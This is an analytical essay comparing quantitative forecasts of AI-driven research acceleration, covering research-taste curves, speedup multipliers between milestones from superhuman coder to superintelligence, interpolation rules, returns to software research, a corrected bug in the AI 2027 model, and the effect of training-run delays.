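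The strongest reason to expect a much lower plateau is that better research taste can only save experiments that would have been wasted on bad ideas. Suppose a lab has 100 plausible ideas and only one works. Testing them in random order takes about 50 experiments on average, and perfect taste reduces this to one, so taste can contribute at most a factor of 50. If the best human researchers would find the right idea within five tries, superhuman taste could add at most a factor of 5. To exceed this limit, an AI would have to work out results without running the experiments. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* suggests that an AI with enough taste could do this by drawing on experiments that people have already run. Otherwise, the supply of compute limits the pace of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the limit on how many experiments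 a lab can run at once as one of two major obstacles to accelerating progress.

Taste may also depend on a steady supply of results. Researchers learn which experiments are informative largely by running them, and what they have learned goes out of date as methods change. If an AI made progress 10 times as fast, its experience would go out of date 10 times as fast, but a fixed supply of chips would limit how quickly it could gain more. This would matter less if taste carried over well from old methods to new ones.

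A further doubt about ASI concerns the step from excelling at AI research to excelling at everything else. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people who expect slower progress often think this step will have to wait for data from other fields, which faster AI research doesn't supply. He finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't defend it in detail. If it exists, a lab could have a very high multiplier for AI research long before it had an ASI, and a model that ties the value of 2,000 to ASI would assign it to the wrong milestone.

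### The research taste curve in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model doesn't assign a multiplier to the SIAR or to ASI. It calculates how good an AI's research taste is at each level of effective compute, and the speedup follows from that. The curve has two main parameters:

- The median-to-top taste multiplier is the taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, relative to the median researcher's.
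- The taste slope is how many standard deviations an AI's taste rises for a given increase in effective compute. The LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, states it per year of progress at the 2025 pace.

With a median-to-top multiplier of 4, each standard deviation multiplies taste by 4^(1/3.1), or about 1.56. With a slope of 2.3, a year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace multiplies an AI's taste by 1.56^2.3, or about 2.8.

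In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues revised these parameters after a forthcoming evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research suggested faster progress than they had expected. Lifland raised both of his median estimates, while Kokotajlo left his unchanged because his slope was already higher. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the parameters, with the best researcher placed at the 99.9th percentile and any limit on taste ignored.

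| Estimate | Median-to-top multiplier | Slope | Growth in taste per year of progress | Progress needed from best researcher to SIAR | SIAR's taste relative to the best researcher's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August 2026 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 times | 3.0 years | 14 times |
| Lifland, from August 2026 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.8 times | 2.7 years | 16 times |
| Halstead | 4.35 | 2.69 | 3.6 times | 2.3 years | 19 times |
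| Kokotajlo | About 4 | 3 | 3.8 times | 2.1 years | 16 times |

These are years of progress at the 2025 pace, so they would take less calendar time if research sped up.

All four estimates put the SIAR further above the best researcher than AI 2027's factor of 10, but the model's median takeoff is slower than AI 2027's. Taste gains build on each other less strongly in the model, which AI Futures Project attributes mainly to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves.

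AI Futures Project based the slope on how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various other measures. If AI took a year and a half to go from the level of a median person to that of a top performer 3.1 standard deviations higher, the slope on that measure would be about 2.1. This is better evidence than a guess about an AI nobody has seen, but it is probably biased towards fast progress. A measure can be included only if AI has already made substantial progress on it, and such measures usually have clear scores that developers can train against. Research taste is harder to score, and the slope may change once AI leaves the human range.

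The curve also needs a starting point, and tests of present-day AI give conflicting results about where that point is. The best model in Sherburn's benchmark did better than human experts at designing experiments, while the best model in a test by Anthropic did worse than human researchers at judging research proposals. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues selected versions of the model to match recent estimates of AI's effect on progress. In those versions, AI typically had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026.

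The model multiplies taste by the number of completed experiments, so limited compute restricts the number of experiments but not the benefit of choosing better ones. AI 2027 makes the same assumption. The model does limit taste itself. AI Futures Project reports that this limit slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on the takeoff to ASI. That result depends on where the modellers set the limit, and they have no direct evidence for where it should be.

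Using a single slope for all of research taste is another simplification. ronbodkin separates predicting which small-scale results will hold at large scale from judging whether a better score reflects real value. A lab can check the first skill by running the larger experiment, but feedback on the second is slow and easy to game, so ronbodkin has the second improve by only 0.5 standard deviations per year of progress, compared with 3 for the first. In this version of the model, lowering the slope for judging real value from 3 to 0.5 moves the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything from June 2027 to February 2029.

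## Filling in the values between milestones and converting them to calendar time

A milestone's multiplier describes the AI a lab has on the day it reaches that milestone. To forecast when the next milestone arrives, a modeller also needs to know how much research lies between the two and how quickly the multiplier rises during that research. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long humans alone would take to close each gap, then divide that time by a multiplier that rises as the work proceeds.

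### How much work lies between the milestones

For the step from the superhuman coder (SC) to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the human-only time depends on what the first SC lacks. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider four cases:

- The first SC is already a SAR, or very close to one (15% likely), so the step takes no time.
- The lab needs new training tasks that use no more compute than the SC's did (25%). Building and testing them takes people about 2 years.
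- The training tasks need much more compute, for example because teams of agents work on large research projects (30%). People first have to make training more efficient, which takes about 5 years.
- The lab needs a scientific advance, such as a way for AI to learn from much less data (30%). This also takes about 5 years.

They replace the last three cases with a single lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. These durations are guesses. They expect the scientific advance to take years but not decades, because researchers overcame many similar obstacles in the past decade.

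A formula produces the two later values. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research raises the value of an AI's labour by the same factor. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is by definition twice as far above the SAR as the SAR is above an automated median researcher, so reaching it takes twice as many doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the field will have done about 10 years of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches the median researcher, and that people would need 5 more years to reach the SAR. Cumulative research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. Growing by that factor twice more takes it to

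15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years,

which is 19 years beyond the SAR.

They estimate that the step from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is 1.5 times as large as the step from SAR to SIAR. A step the size of SAR to SIAR multiplies cumulative research by 2.25, so one and a half such steps take it from 34 years to about 114, an increase of 80 years. Their simulation, which also varies the inputs, gives a median of 95 years.

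Both values depend heavily on the guess that people would need 5 years to get from the median researcher to the SAR. If they needed only 3, the same formula would give 9 years for the step to the SIAR and 26 for the step to ASI. If they needed 10, the step to the SIAR would take 60 years. The uncertainty in this guess also explains why the forecast's ranges are so wide. Its 80% interval is 1 to 25 years, and putting those endpoints into the formula gives 2.3 and about 390 years for the step to the SIAR, close to the reported interval of 2.3 to 380.

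### Dividing by a rising multiplier

Let T be the human-only time for a gap, a the multiplier at its start and b the multiplier at its end. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise exponentially, so when the lab has done a share s of the work, the multiplier is

a × (b/a)^s.

A small piece of the work, worth T × ds years of human effort, takes that long divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the pieces from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

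calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the step from SC to SAR, this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / ln 5, or 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only time | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time from the formula | Median in the simulation | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 and 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 and 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years | 64 |
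| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years | 594 |

The first row differs because the 4-year figure excludes the 15% chance that the step takes no time. Including that chance lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.34 years, which rounds to the reported 0.3.

The three calendar times add up to about 10 months, but the forecast's median dates put ASI 13 months after the SC. Both figures can come from the same simulation because each step has a small chance of taking very long, which usually makes the median of the total time higher than the sum of the steps' medians.

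The lab spends most of the time between two milestones at the lower speeds, so the average multiplier is much closer to the starting value than to the final one. The first half of the work between SC and SAR takes 69% of the calendar time. A given percentage error in the SC's multiplier therefore changes the estimated time for this step more than the same percentage error in the SAR's.

With fixed multipliers, calendar time is proportional to human-only time, so we can check the published ranges. For the step from SAR to SIAR, human-only times of 2.3 and 380 years convert to 0.04 and 6 years, but Kokotajlo and Lifland report 0.04 and 56 years. The 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6, because their interval for the SIAR's arrival date ends in 2034.

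The professional forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated this step, assuming a SAR arrives in 2027. Their median human-only time was lower, at 11.5 years, but their median calendar time was higher, at one year. Together, these medians imply an average multiplier of about 12 instead of 64. The forecasters disagreed with AI 2027 more about the speedup than about how much work remained.

### Other ways of filling the gap

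The simplest alternative is to keep the lower multiplier until the lab reaches the next milestone. Another is to raise the multiplier linearly with the work completed, which gives a calendar time of T × ln(b/a) / (b − a).

| Rule | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower value until the next milestone | 0.80 years | 0.76 years | 0.38 years | 23 months |
| Exponential | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 10 months |
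| Linear | 0.32 years | 0.19 years | 0.11 years | 8 months |

Keeping the lower value is the least realistic rule, since it assumes that an AI on the verge of becoming a SAR helps no more than the first SC did. It still gives an upper limit on how long each step takes, if the multipliers at the milestones are right. The linear rule assigns large gains to early improvements. Halfway from SAR to SIAR, its multiplier is about 138, compared with 79 under the exponential rule.

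"Exponential" is ambiguous unless the modeller specifies what the multiplier rises with. The medians Kokotajlo and Lifland report fit only a multiplier that rises exponentially with the work completed. They describe their interpolation as taking place over time, which could mean calendar time, but a multiplier that rose exponentially in calendar time would produce the same durations as the linear rule in the table (0.32, 0.19 and 0.11 years). A multiplier that rises exponentially with work grows faster than exponentially in calendar time, because each doubling takes the same amount of work and the lab does that work twice as fast as before.

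The rule produces odd jumps at the milestones. Each doubling of the multiplier takes 1.7 years of human work between SC and SAR, 5.7 years after the SAR, and almost 32 after the SIAR. In calendar time, the last doubling before the SAR takes about 36 days, and the next one takes 60. Nothing about a SAR should make the multiplier suddenly grow more slowly. This happens because the rule divides a continuous process into three parts and assumes constant difficulty within each.

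A rule more consistent with the formula behind the 19 and 95 years would increase the multiplier by the same factor for each doubling of cumulative research. The multiplier would then rise fastest at the start of each gap, when a year of work adds the largest percentage to cumulative research. With the same multipliers at the milestones, the two later steps would take about 0.25 and 0.13 years instead of 0.30 and 0.16. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the human-only times, so the exponential rule is a reasonable simplification once AI has automated coding.

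All of these rules assume that a lab can use each improvement as soon as it finds it. This is a strong assumption for the step from SIAR to ASI, which takes 58 days. Large training runs often take longer than that. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that in their scenario the lab mostly continues training its existing AI after the SC rather than starting again from scratch. Forethought tests a variant of its model in which the lab does retrain from scratch, so training runs have to become shorter as progress speeds up. If software would otherwise have to double five times for the pace of progress to double, in this variant it has to double six times, because the lab uses one doubling to halve the length of its training runs. This barely changes the results. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. AI Futures Project found a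 larger effect in August 2026, when it began to simulate the leading lab's training runs explicitly. The change made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

### The run-up to the superhuman coder

The choice of rule matters much more before the SC, when the multiplier is close to 1. Suppose AI speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.1 today and by 5 when the SC arrives. The table shows three ways to fill in the values between, and the calendar time each gives for software research that would take people five years.

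| What rises steadily with the work completed | Multiplier halfway | Time for five years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| The multiplier, linearly | 3.05 | 1.9 years |
| The multiplier, exponentially | 2.35 | 2.3 years |
| The multiplier minus 1, exponentially | 1.63 | 2.9 years |

Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the pace that AI adds. A multiplier of 1.1 means AI adds 10%. Under the last rule, going from 10% to 20% is as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The multiplier can never fall below 1, however far back a modeller extends the curve. For large multipliers, the subtraction makes almost no difference. It would lengthen the step from SC to SAR only from 0.40 to 0.41 years.

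Lifland and Jurkovic meant to use this last rule in AI 2027's timelines forecast, which predicts when the SC will arrive, but their code left out the subtraction. In June 2025, the blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, extended the published equation back to 2022 and found that it gave a multiplier of about 0.6. A value below 1 would mean that AI had slowed research down, which contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools from 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. titotal calculated that the multiplier at the SC would have to be only 1.17 for the equation to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the simulation.

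According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, the cause was a bug. Lifland's median multipliers were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the SC. The code used their geometric mean, 3.06, as the halfway value. The intended rule subtracts 1 from each multiplier, takes the geometric mean of the results (0.1 and 7.5), and adds 1 back, which gives 1.87. The simulated AI therefore sped up research far too much in the years before the SC. Fixing this bug alone makes the median arrival of the SC about nine months later. Together with other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the fix moves Lifland's median in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029.

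AI Futures Project checked the intended rule by collecting six people's estimates of the multiplier for past AI systems before looking at what the corrected curve implied. The curve roughly matched the estimates. But all six people had worked on the forecasts or were research fellows with the project, and none of the estimates were measurements. The match therefore shows only that the corrected curve fits the team's beliefs about the past, which may be inaccurate.

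The reply also describes a smaller error in the starting value. The 1.1 multiplier is relative to research without AI, but the code applied it to the pace of progress in 2024. AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08 that year, so the simulation counted that speedup twice.

When AI Futures Project released the AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025, it said that its old forecast's multipliers between the present and the SC were much higher than the new model's. It attributed about half of the difference to the bug and the other half to an interpolation rule that was too optimistic. Even with the bug fixed, the old curve overestimated how much AI would speed up progress before it could automate coding.

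With median settings, the new model predicts an SC almost five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to the smaller effect of AI help before the SC. Those two years include the effects of both the lower multipliers and the correction for ignoring diminishing returns to research. The new model calculates the speedup at each level of ability, so it no longer needs an interpolation rule.

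### Forethought's gradual boost

Forethought's main simulation starts at ASARA, so only its "gradual boost" variant requires values for the run-up to ASARA. In this variant, AI initially adds 10% to the usual pace of software progress, and this boost rises linearly over five years to a maximum of between 2 and 32 times that pace. The boost is added to the usual pace, so at the median maximum of 8, progress is nine times as fast as usual. The boost depends on compute, which doubles 12 times in those five years and then stops growing.

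This ramp in Forethought's variant rises with calendar time, so faster research doesn't bring the full boost any sooner. AI 2027's multiplier instead rises as work is completed. Because Forethought's ramp is a straight line, AI has a large effect early on, and after two and a half years software progress is about five times as fast as usual. If the boost rose exponentially between the same two values, progress at that point would be only 1.9 times as fast.

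Over the whole ramp, the straight line adds up to about 25 years of ordinary software progress, compared with 14 for an exponential boost. This doesn't fit well with another of the variant's assumptions, since Forethought allows only three extra orders of magnitude of software progress for the run-up. At its assumed rate of half an order of magnitude a year, five years at the ordinary pace would use up 2.5 of those three, and 25 years of progress would require more than 12. With the median distance of 14 orders of magnitude, most of the possible improvement would have been made before AI had fully automated research, unless diminishing returns slowed progress first.

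The variant also exaggerates the feedback during the ramp. Its equations let better software increase research labour from the first day, as though AI already did all of the research, and then add the boost on top. With median settings, this feedback initially makes each doubling of software about 8% quicker than the last, even with a constant boost.

In the variant, the chance of fitting at least ten years of AI progress into one year rises from 17% to 32%, but the chance of fitting in at least three years hardly changes, from 56% to 59%. Because of the problems with the ramp, the increase to 32% is weak evidence that simulating the run-up makes a very fast takeoff more likely.

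### Extrapolating coding uplift to the automated coder

To interpolate, a modeller needs to know how far away the next milestone is. AI 2027's timelines forecast estimated this distance mainly from time horizons, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The forecasters therefore had to guess what time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in AI Futures Project's announcement that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed.

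By August 2026, AI Futures Project thought there was enough data to try extrapolating coding uplift. Its simplest method starts from the uplift of present-day AI and extends the trend until it reaches the level of an automated coder (AC). This gives the milestone's date without a separate estimate of the remaining work.

The method assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially in calendar time, which is the corrected rule from the timelines forecast applied to coding alone. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a judgement based on surveys, an experiment and other researchers' views, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the AC. After t months,

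coding uplift = 1 + 2^(t/5).

The uplift is 3 after 5 months, 5 after 10, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20. The part added by AI has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months at 5 months per doubling, so the AC would arrive around May 2028.

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose estimates of their own coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After subtracting 1, the estimates grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The last survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo uses 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believe the uplift is growing more slowly.

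Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerated the added part by the same factor throughout, the doubling time wouldn't change. But if they became more enthusiastic over those seven months, the trend would look faster than it was.

Of the three estimates in the formula, the growth rate has the largest effect on when the AC arrives. A doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 brings the AC forward by more than 6 months, and a doubling time of 8 months delays it by more than a year. If AI currently adds only half as much as Kokotajlo thinks, so that the uplift is 1.5 instead of 2, the AC arrives one doubling time (5 months) later. Raising the uplift required for an AC from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds about 3.5 months. The survey evidence for the growth rate covers only a third as much time as the extrapolation does.

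A constant doubling time also leaves out several influences that the full AI Futures Model includes. As AI speeds up research, both its capabilities and the uplift should grow faster. Slower growth in compute or research staff would slow them. Far from the AC, the full model's uplift follows nearly the same exponential curve as the simple method's, but its doubling time shortens as AI approaches the AC, because people have fewer coding tasks left to hold up the rest. The full model uses the present uplift and its doubling time to estimate how capable an AI has to be to automate coding, then simulates when a lab will reach that level.

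## Testing how far the forecast depends on the multipliers

A modeller can test how much a multiplier matters by changing it and rerunning the forecast. This is easy for AI 2027, where the multipliers are fixed inputs that a short formula converts into calendar time. In the other models, the result also depends on whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial speedup.

### AI 2027 with other multipliers

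With Kokotajlo and Lifland's median inputs, the three steps from superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI) take 10.3 months in total, or about 0.86 years. The table shows how long they take with other multipliers and the same human-only times. Where the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) changes, the later multipliers change in proportion, because Kokotajlo and Lifland derived them from it. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

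| Multipliers | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's values (5, 25, 250 and 2,000) | 4.8 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 10.3 months |
| All halved | 9.5 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 20.5 |
| SC at 2.6 | 7.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 12.8 |
| SAR at 15 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 15.0 |
| SAR at 8 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 24.8 |
| SAR at 139 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| No multiplier above 100 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 11.4 | 20.0 |
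| No multiplier above 25 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 45.6 | 59.5 |

The values of 8 and 139 are the ends of the 90% interval that Kokotajlo and Lifland report for one of their two survey-based estimates of the SAR's multiplier. As the multiplier rises from 8 to 139, the total falls from about 2.1 years to 0.3 years. The low end adds 14.5 months to the forecast, more than twice the 6.5 months that the high end removes. Even at 139, the lab still has to reach the SAR with an SC that starts at a multiplier of 5, and this first step takes up most of the remaining time.

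A ceiling on the multiplier matters only if it is low. A ceiling of 1,000 would add about three days, but a ceiling of 100 would double the total time, and a ceiling of 25 would raise it to five years. Most of the extra time falls between SIAR and ASI, where 95 years of human work remain in the forecast.

### Multipliers compared with human-only times

Calendar time is human-only time divided by a multiplier, so doubling all the human-only times has the same effect as halving all the multipliers. But for the step from SAR to SIAR, human-only time is much more uncertain than the multiplier. Its 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380 years, a ratio of 165. The interval for the SAR's multiplier has a ratio of only 17, even though it is a 90% interval, which should be wider than an 80% one. If both inputs are independent and roughly lognormal, human-only time accounts for about 84% of the variance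 in the logarithm of this step's duration.

Human-only time matters even more in the last step, where its interval runs from 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. At AI 2027's multipliers, the step would take between a day and a half and about 1,700 years. No plausible change to the multipliers would alter the step's length by nearly as much.

Keeping the multipliers fixed in the simulation therefore affects the spread of the forecast for the later steps less than it might seem. For the step from SAR to SIAR, including uncertainty about the multipliers would raise the ratio between the upper and lower ends of the 80% interval from 165 to about 260. The median date, however, depends on the multipliers as much as on the human-only times.

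Human-only time dominates the variance partly because Kokotajlo and Lifland are so uncertain about it. Three of the professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a much narrower range for the same step, from 1.75 to 27 years. With that range, the SAR's multiplier would account for about 40% of the variance instead of 16%. A forecaster who is fairly confident about how much research remains should therefore put more effort into estimating the multiplier.

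### What the returns to research add

In Forethought's model, doubling the initial speedup makes everything happen twice as fast and doubles the maximum pace of progress. It doesn't affect how far software improves or whether progress accelerates. That depends mainly on the returns to software research, r. After each doubling of software, the model calculates how long the next one will take:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

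Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Forethought's median for p is 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. The model lowers r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve further. Even an explosion that starts with a high r therefore eventually slows down. The table shows what Forethought's range for r implies when p is 0.3.

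| r when AI automates research | Change in length from the first doubling to the second | Share of the distance to the limits over which progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (lower bound) | 37% longer | None |
| 1.2 (median) | 3% shorter | 17% |
| 3.6 (upper bound) | 14% shorter | 72% |

With the median r, progress accelerates only slightly and not for long, so the pace never rises far above its initial level.

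Forethought estimates a 57% chance that the explosion fits at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance that it fits at least ten. Each of these is a year of total AI progress at the recent pace, from both compute and software, so with compute fixed, three of them require six years of software progress.

This lets us check how much of the result comes from the initial speedup alone. If the pace never changed after automation, three years of progress in one year would require a speedup of at least 6. Under Forethought's range of 2 to 32, the chance of a speedup that large is 60%. The next table shows the same comparison for Forethought's other results.

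| Progress and period | Speedup needed at a constant pace | Chance of that speedup | Forethought's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years in one year | 6 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years in one year | 20 | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years in four months | 18 | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years in four months | 60 | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the simulations that accelerate and those that slow down roughly cancel out, so the range for the initial speedup would have given nearly the same forecast without any feedback. Over four months, however, acceleration doubles the chance of three years of progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years.

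The four-month results also show the effect of lower multipliers. Dividing every initial speedup by 3 would make each simulation take three times as long, so whatever now happens in four months would take a year. The chance of three years of progress in one year would then fall from 57% to 41%, and the chance of ten years of progress would fall from 18% to 12%. If the pace were constant, the chance of three years of progress would fall from 60% to 21%. Acceleration therefore makes the forecast less sensitive to the multiplier, because enough acceleration makes up for a slow start.

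### How Forethought estimates r

The median of 1.2 is the result of several large adjustments. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's finding in computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. It then makes five changes:

- Better training efficiency also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies of the same AI. This doubles r to 2.8.
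- Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, raise it to about 4.
- Experiment compute stops growing in the simulation, which lowers it to about 3.
- Researchers can no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger hardware, which lowers it to 1.7.
- Returns get worse as software approaches its limits, which lowers it to 1.2 by 2030.

The first adjustment alone could determine whether progress accelerates. Forethought's factor of 2 is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If everything else scales in proportion, r is about 1.02 with the lower estimate and 1.5 with the higher.

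The underlying data vary too. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought reports OpenAI's estimates of how long training efficiency took to double, which range from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. For the same growth in research effort, a doubling time twice as long halves r. Given this evidence, a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r seems reasonable, and about 58% of that range is above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

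### Why AI 2027 has higher returns

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate an r of about 4 from their forecast. In that forecast, getting from an automated median researcher to a SAR takes 5 years of human work. Added to 10 years of earlier research, this increases cumulative effort by about 0.6 doublings. They expect those 5 years of work to raise the progress multiplier fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and 2.3 divided by 0.6 is about 4.

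The 80% interval for those 5 years corresponds to an r between 1.3 and 17. r would fall below 1 only if people needed more than 40 years. AI 2027's forecast therefore implies that acceleration after full automation is very likely, while Forethought considers it only somewhat more likely than not.

AI Futures Project later reported that the finished forecast used an r of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. The second figure follows from the multipliers. The step from SIAR to ASI multiplies the speedup by 8, which is three doublings, while cumulative research grows from 34 to 129 years, or 1.92 doublings. Dividing 3 by 1.92 gives 1.56. The same calculation for the step from SAR to SIAR gives about 2.8.

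Scaling all of AI 2027's multipliers by the same factor therefore only rescales time and leaves r unchanged, as in Forethought's model, but changing the ratios between them also changes r. For example, if the survey of researchers had found a twofold gap in research taste instead of a 3.25-fold one, the SIAR's multiplier would be 100 instead of 250, and r for that step would fall from 2.8 to 1.7.

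The two teams disagree mainly about how to count new abilities. Davidson usually measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match an old AI's performance. Kokotajlo and Lifland also want to know how much more compute the old algorithms would need to match a new AI. The second figure could be far larger, because some old methods might never reach the new level with any amount of compute. Davidson doubles r to allow for this, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think that is too little. They have a good point about what the usual measurements leave out, but their figure of 4 comes from a guess about human-only time, not from a better measurement.

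Other researchers think r is lower than either team does. Kokotajlo and Lifland discuss an argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiment compute and data, and that any explosion would improve efficiency less than tenfold. Davidson's estimate has fallen from about 2 in 2022 to 1.2. In a rough calculation, Forethought found that its model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

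### What changed in the December 2025 revision

With median parameters, the AI Futures Model puts the SC in December 2031, about five years later than the old model's date of January 2027. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to weaker AI help before the SC, and about one each to slower expected growth in compute and staff, the addition of experiment compute to the model, and updated estimates of other parameters. The comparison assumes that the length of the coding tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially in both models. If growth is exponential in the old model, its SC date is September 2028 and the difference shrinks to 3.25 years.

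After full automation, the new model relies on research taste to keep progress accelerating. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* explains the idea with an AI that starts with the research taste of a top human expert and does research to double it. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, taste can keep improving faster and faster without extra compute. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

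In the model, each doubling of effective compute raises taste by m doublings, while each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress harder by β doublings. With compute fixed, each doubling of the speedup takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. AI 2027's model had a ratio of about 0.7, meaning that each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

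Results vary widely around the median. Progress from taste alone accelerates in 38% of simulations, and in 17% it accelerates at least as strongly as in AI 2027. Growing compute and further automation of coding also speed up takeoff, so a lab can still reach ASI quickly even if progress from taste alone doesn't accelerate. Using the new model with his own parameters, Lifland gets a 26% chance of going from automated coder (AC) to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and manufacturing.

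Small differences in how fast taste improves can change the median case. Lifland's August 2026 estimates raise the growth of taste from 2.4 to 2.8 times per year of progress. If the other parameters stayed the same, each doubling would then take about 7% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer. Kokotajlo's estimate of 3.8 would make each doubling about 11% shorter than the last.

The model's sensitivity analysis supports this. The speed of takeoff from AC to ASI is most sensitive to the taste slope. Other important parameters include:

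- how far AI has to advance beyond a SAR to outperform top experts in most fields;
- how fast software was improving in 2024;
- how much better the top researchers' taste is than the median researcher's;
- how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute;
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour;
- how good an AC's research taste is.

Unlimited coding labour, the closest equivalent to AI 2027's multiplier for the SC, is one of several important parameters but not the main one.

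The arrival of the AC depends on different inputs. In the original version of the model, these were mainly the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, how quickly that length was growing, and the length required for an AC. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much these inputs matter. Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 to 4 months and lowered the length required for an AC from three years to one. The update doesn't list a change to any milestone's multiplier among the reasons for the shift.

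The speedup from present-day AI now influences the forecasts more. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected one in 2027 because of a new estimate of how much AI was already accelerating progress.

### Why retraining limits large multipliers

A better algorithm doesn't help a lab's AI researchers until the lab has used it to train them. If training takes a fixed amount of time, raising the multiplier shortens only the research in between. Suppose each of AI 2027's three steps ends with a three-month training run that nothing can shorten. This adds nine months to every total in the first table:

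| SAR's multiplier | Without the training runs | With three three-month runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24.8 months | 33.8 months |
| 25 | 10.3 months | 19.3 months |
| 139 | 3.8 months | 12.8 months |

Without the training runs, takeoff lasts 6.6 times as long at a multiplier of 8 as at 139, but including them reduces the ratio to 2.6. The example assumes more training delay than Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, in which the lab mostly continues training an existing AI, but any improvement that requires new training involves some delay of this kind.

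A lab can avoid a fixed delay by making its training runs shorter. With the same chips, a run that lasts a tenth as long uses a tenth of the compute, so training has to become ten times as efficient to produce an equally capable AI. That takes about 3.3 doublings of efficiency, which the lab could otherwise have used to make the AI more capable. Forethought considers this a plausible way around the delay, because better algorithms have steadily reduced the compute needed for training.

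The retraining variant of Forethought's model assumes that the lab does this. If x is the exponent in the doubling-time formula, the variant replaces it with

x / (1 + |x|).

With an r of 2.5 and a p of 0.3, x is −0.18 and the new exponent is about −0.15. Each doubling of software then takes about 10% less time than the last, compared with 12% less in the main model. The change also makes progress slow more gradually when r is below 1, because the lab can again do longer training runs.

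The chance of ten years of progress in one year is 19% with retraining and 17% without it. The difference could easily be chance variation between runs, since the main simulation gives 18% for the same case without retraining. Forethought also assumes that its initial speedup of 2 to 32 already allows for training time, and applies the retraining adjustment only to later changes in the pace, so the variant can't test whether three-month training runs would rule out an initial speedup of 32.

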